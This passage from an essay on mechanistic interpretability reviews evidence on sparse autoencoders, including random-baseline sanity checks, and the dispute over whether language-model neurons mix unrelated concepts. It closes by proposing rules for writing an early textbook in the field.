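A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. An encoder turns the activity x of a layer into a long list of scores z, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each score by a learned direction d and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ. (Both parts usually add a constant as well.) Training minimises

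‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |zⱼ|

so the autoencoder has to reproduce x using as little total score as possible.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activity (0.6, 0.8) exactly as 0.6A + 0.8B, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or as C alone, with a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours C. If the text contained the concepts A and B, the autoencoder would represent them as a single concept that wasn't there, and the reconstruction error would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

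Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small language models in 2023, and soon after to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. To find out what each of an autoencoder's scores stands for, they usually ask another language model to describe the passages where the score is high. They then test whether the description predicts where the score is high in other passages.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' weight test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' scores did about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. The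 test could detect failure, since the descriptions did little better than chance when the researchers gave every word a fresh random code each time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues defend the autoencoders by suggesting that they could be describing random networks correctly. Text is already sparse, because any one concept is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. They also found a difference that the standard measures miss. In the trained model's later layers, the autoencoders' scores depended less on single words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those from random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. They therefore consider the standard measures useful but insufficient, and want researchers to compare with random networks routinely.

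Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They made each activity pattern, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, all equally likely. One type of autoencoder, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. Three other types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

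They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding one part at or near its random starting values. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts from single scores | 0.69 | 0.72 |
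| Editing facts by changing scores | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random, despite their name, because the researchers still trained either the encoder or the decoder in each one. The mildest baseline let every decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction that moves this far can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma-2-2B, the model they used. The results therefore show that good scores on these four measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts, but they don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

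Researchers had doubts about autoencoders before either paper appeared. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the field did not know how to evaluate autoencoders, but guessed that they could still be useful. The company Goodfire had meanwhile built a public tool based on autoencoders, which it described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* and retired in February 2026.

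### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence.

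Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce that evidence. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a car neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons, and they presented this as superposition. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network reads the car back out of the dog neurons, so nothing was hidden there. Introductions for beginners had used another neuron, which responded to cats and cars, to teach that a single neuron can stand for two unrelated things. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's view that this neuron detected a V shape common to both.

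Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain some of the difference, but so may the definition of a job. Cammarata concedes that the estimate depends on how much weak activity is counted and what is regarded as a single thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

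Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another Qwen model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using their written descriptions of neurons, passages that activated a neuron could be distinguished from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with any given neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

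Anthropic published related results on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic because it fires on unrelated texts, but it adds the same name in both cases. Both observations are correct, so much of the dispute is over which of them should count. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

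Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models against the same 2.9% limit on added error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a single clear function, nobody could read them all to explain one token, which somewhat supports Hilton's doubt.

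The two sides may also be looking at different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. In one demonstration, a small artificial network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

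### How newcomers learn about this branch

People entering mechanistic interpretability learn mostly from reviews, blog posts and online exercises, such as Bereska and Gavves's long 2024 review and the ARENA training programme's exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders. Much of this material covers the methods' limitations more openly than doubts about the premise behind them. For example, the post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 17 November 2026) begins by defining neuronal superposition as a neuron activating on many unrelated concepts, and treats it as established. It calls learned dictionaries only "a potential solution", so readers learn that these may not work, but it doesn't mention that researchers dispute superposition itself.

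The research agenda has moved as well. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year Anthropic's team shifted from mainly trying to break networks down into interpretable components towards work with nearer benefits for safety, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words. Lindsey attributes the shift to urgent safety needs, so it doesn't refute the older programme. Still, a textbook built around sparse autoencoders in 2024 would already need rewriting.

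### Four rules for an early textbook

One possible rule is to write the chapters on questions and evaluation before any chapter on methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim sketched such a scheme in 2017. Guided backpropagation would have fared badly under this rule, because a natural question about a classifier is why it chose one class over another, and the method gave almost the same map for Nie and colleagues' image of a cat whichever class they asked about. SHAP would have come under the question of why a prediction differs from the average. A rejected applicant's question about what to change would have led to a different chapter, on changing the input and running the model again. The rule would have helped SHAP's users most, since most objections to SHAP concern people who use it to answer the wrong question. The danger is that textbook authors settle on the wrong evaluation. The four standard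 measures for sparse autoencoders were already in wide use when Korznikov and colleagues showed how little those measures could establish.

Authors could also refuse to recommend a method until it has passed a null test, which compares its explanations of a trained model with those of a model that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation dates from 2014 and failed such tests in 2018, though anyone with a trained network could have reset its weights and seen the problem years earlier. SHAP passes easily because its exact scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, a property called completeness. If random weights change that gap, they must also change the scores. Yet Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell a good classifier's SHAP explanations from those of one trained on random labels. The null test should therefore include readers who try to pick out the trained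 model's explanation.

A test's result can also depend on the size of the model. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2023 study found that, among single-layer networks, scores for autoencoder descriptions clearly separated trained networks from random ones. Their own results show that the gap narrows as models grow. A textbook author who had relied on the 2023 result would have recommended the measure for larger models on which it fails.

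Separating settled from provisional chapters works only if authors sort claims instead of methods. The theorem that singles out Shapley values is settled, and in 2019 an author could easily have put all of SHAP in the settled half of a book because of it. The claim that SHAP scores help people understand a model belonged in the provisional half. Guided backpropagation had a settled rule for passing gradients back from the start, but the meaning of that rule was still open. Sorting claims can be hard. Many authors in 2024 would have called superposition settled, although Cammarata knows of only one published circuit of the kind that introduced it. Authors could require several independent demonstrations before moving a claim to the settled half.

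Of these remedies, only revisable editions can deal with objections that nobody had thought of when the book was written, such as Bilodeau and colleagues' 2022 theorem for a book from 2019. But somebody has to revise them, and a new edition can still contain outdated chapters, as Molnar's chapter on saliency maps shows. It would help if each chapter gave the date when its author last checked the literature. A reader in 2025 who saw "2020" at the top of a chapter on saliency maps would know to look for later work.

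An author who followed these rules could have started writing early. By the end of 2018, they would have had enough evidence for a chapter on how saliency maps work and which of them don't depend on the model. In 2019, they could have written a settled chapter on SHAP's arithmetic and a provisional one on its use. In December 2026, someone writing a first textbook on mechanistic interpretability could explain how to build a sparse autoencoder and how to test it against random baselines, but would have to leave open whether it is better to study the autoencoder's directions or the network's own neurons.
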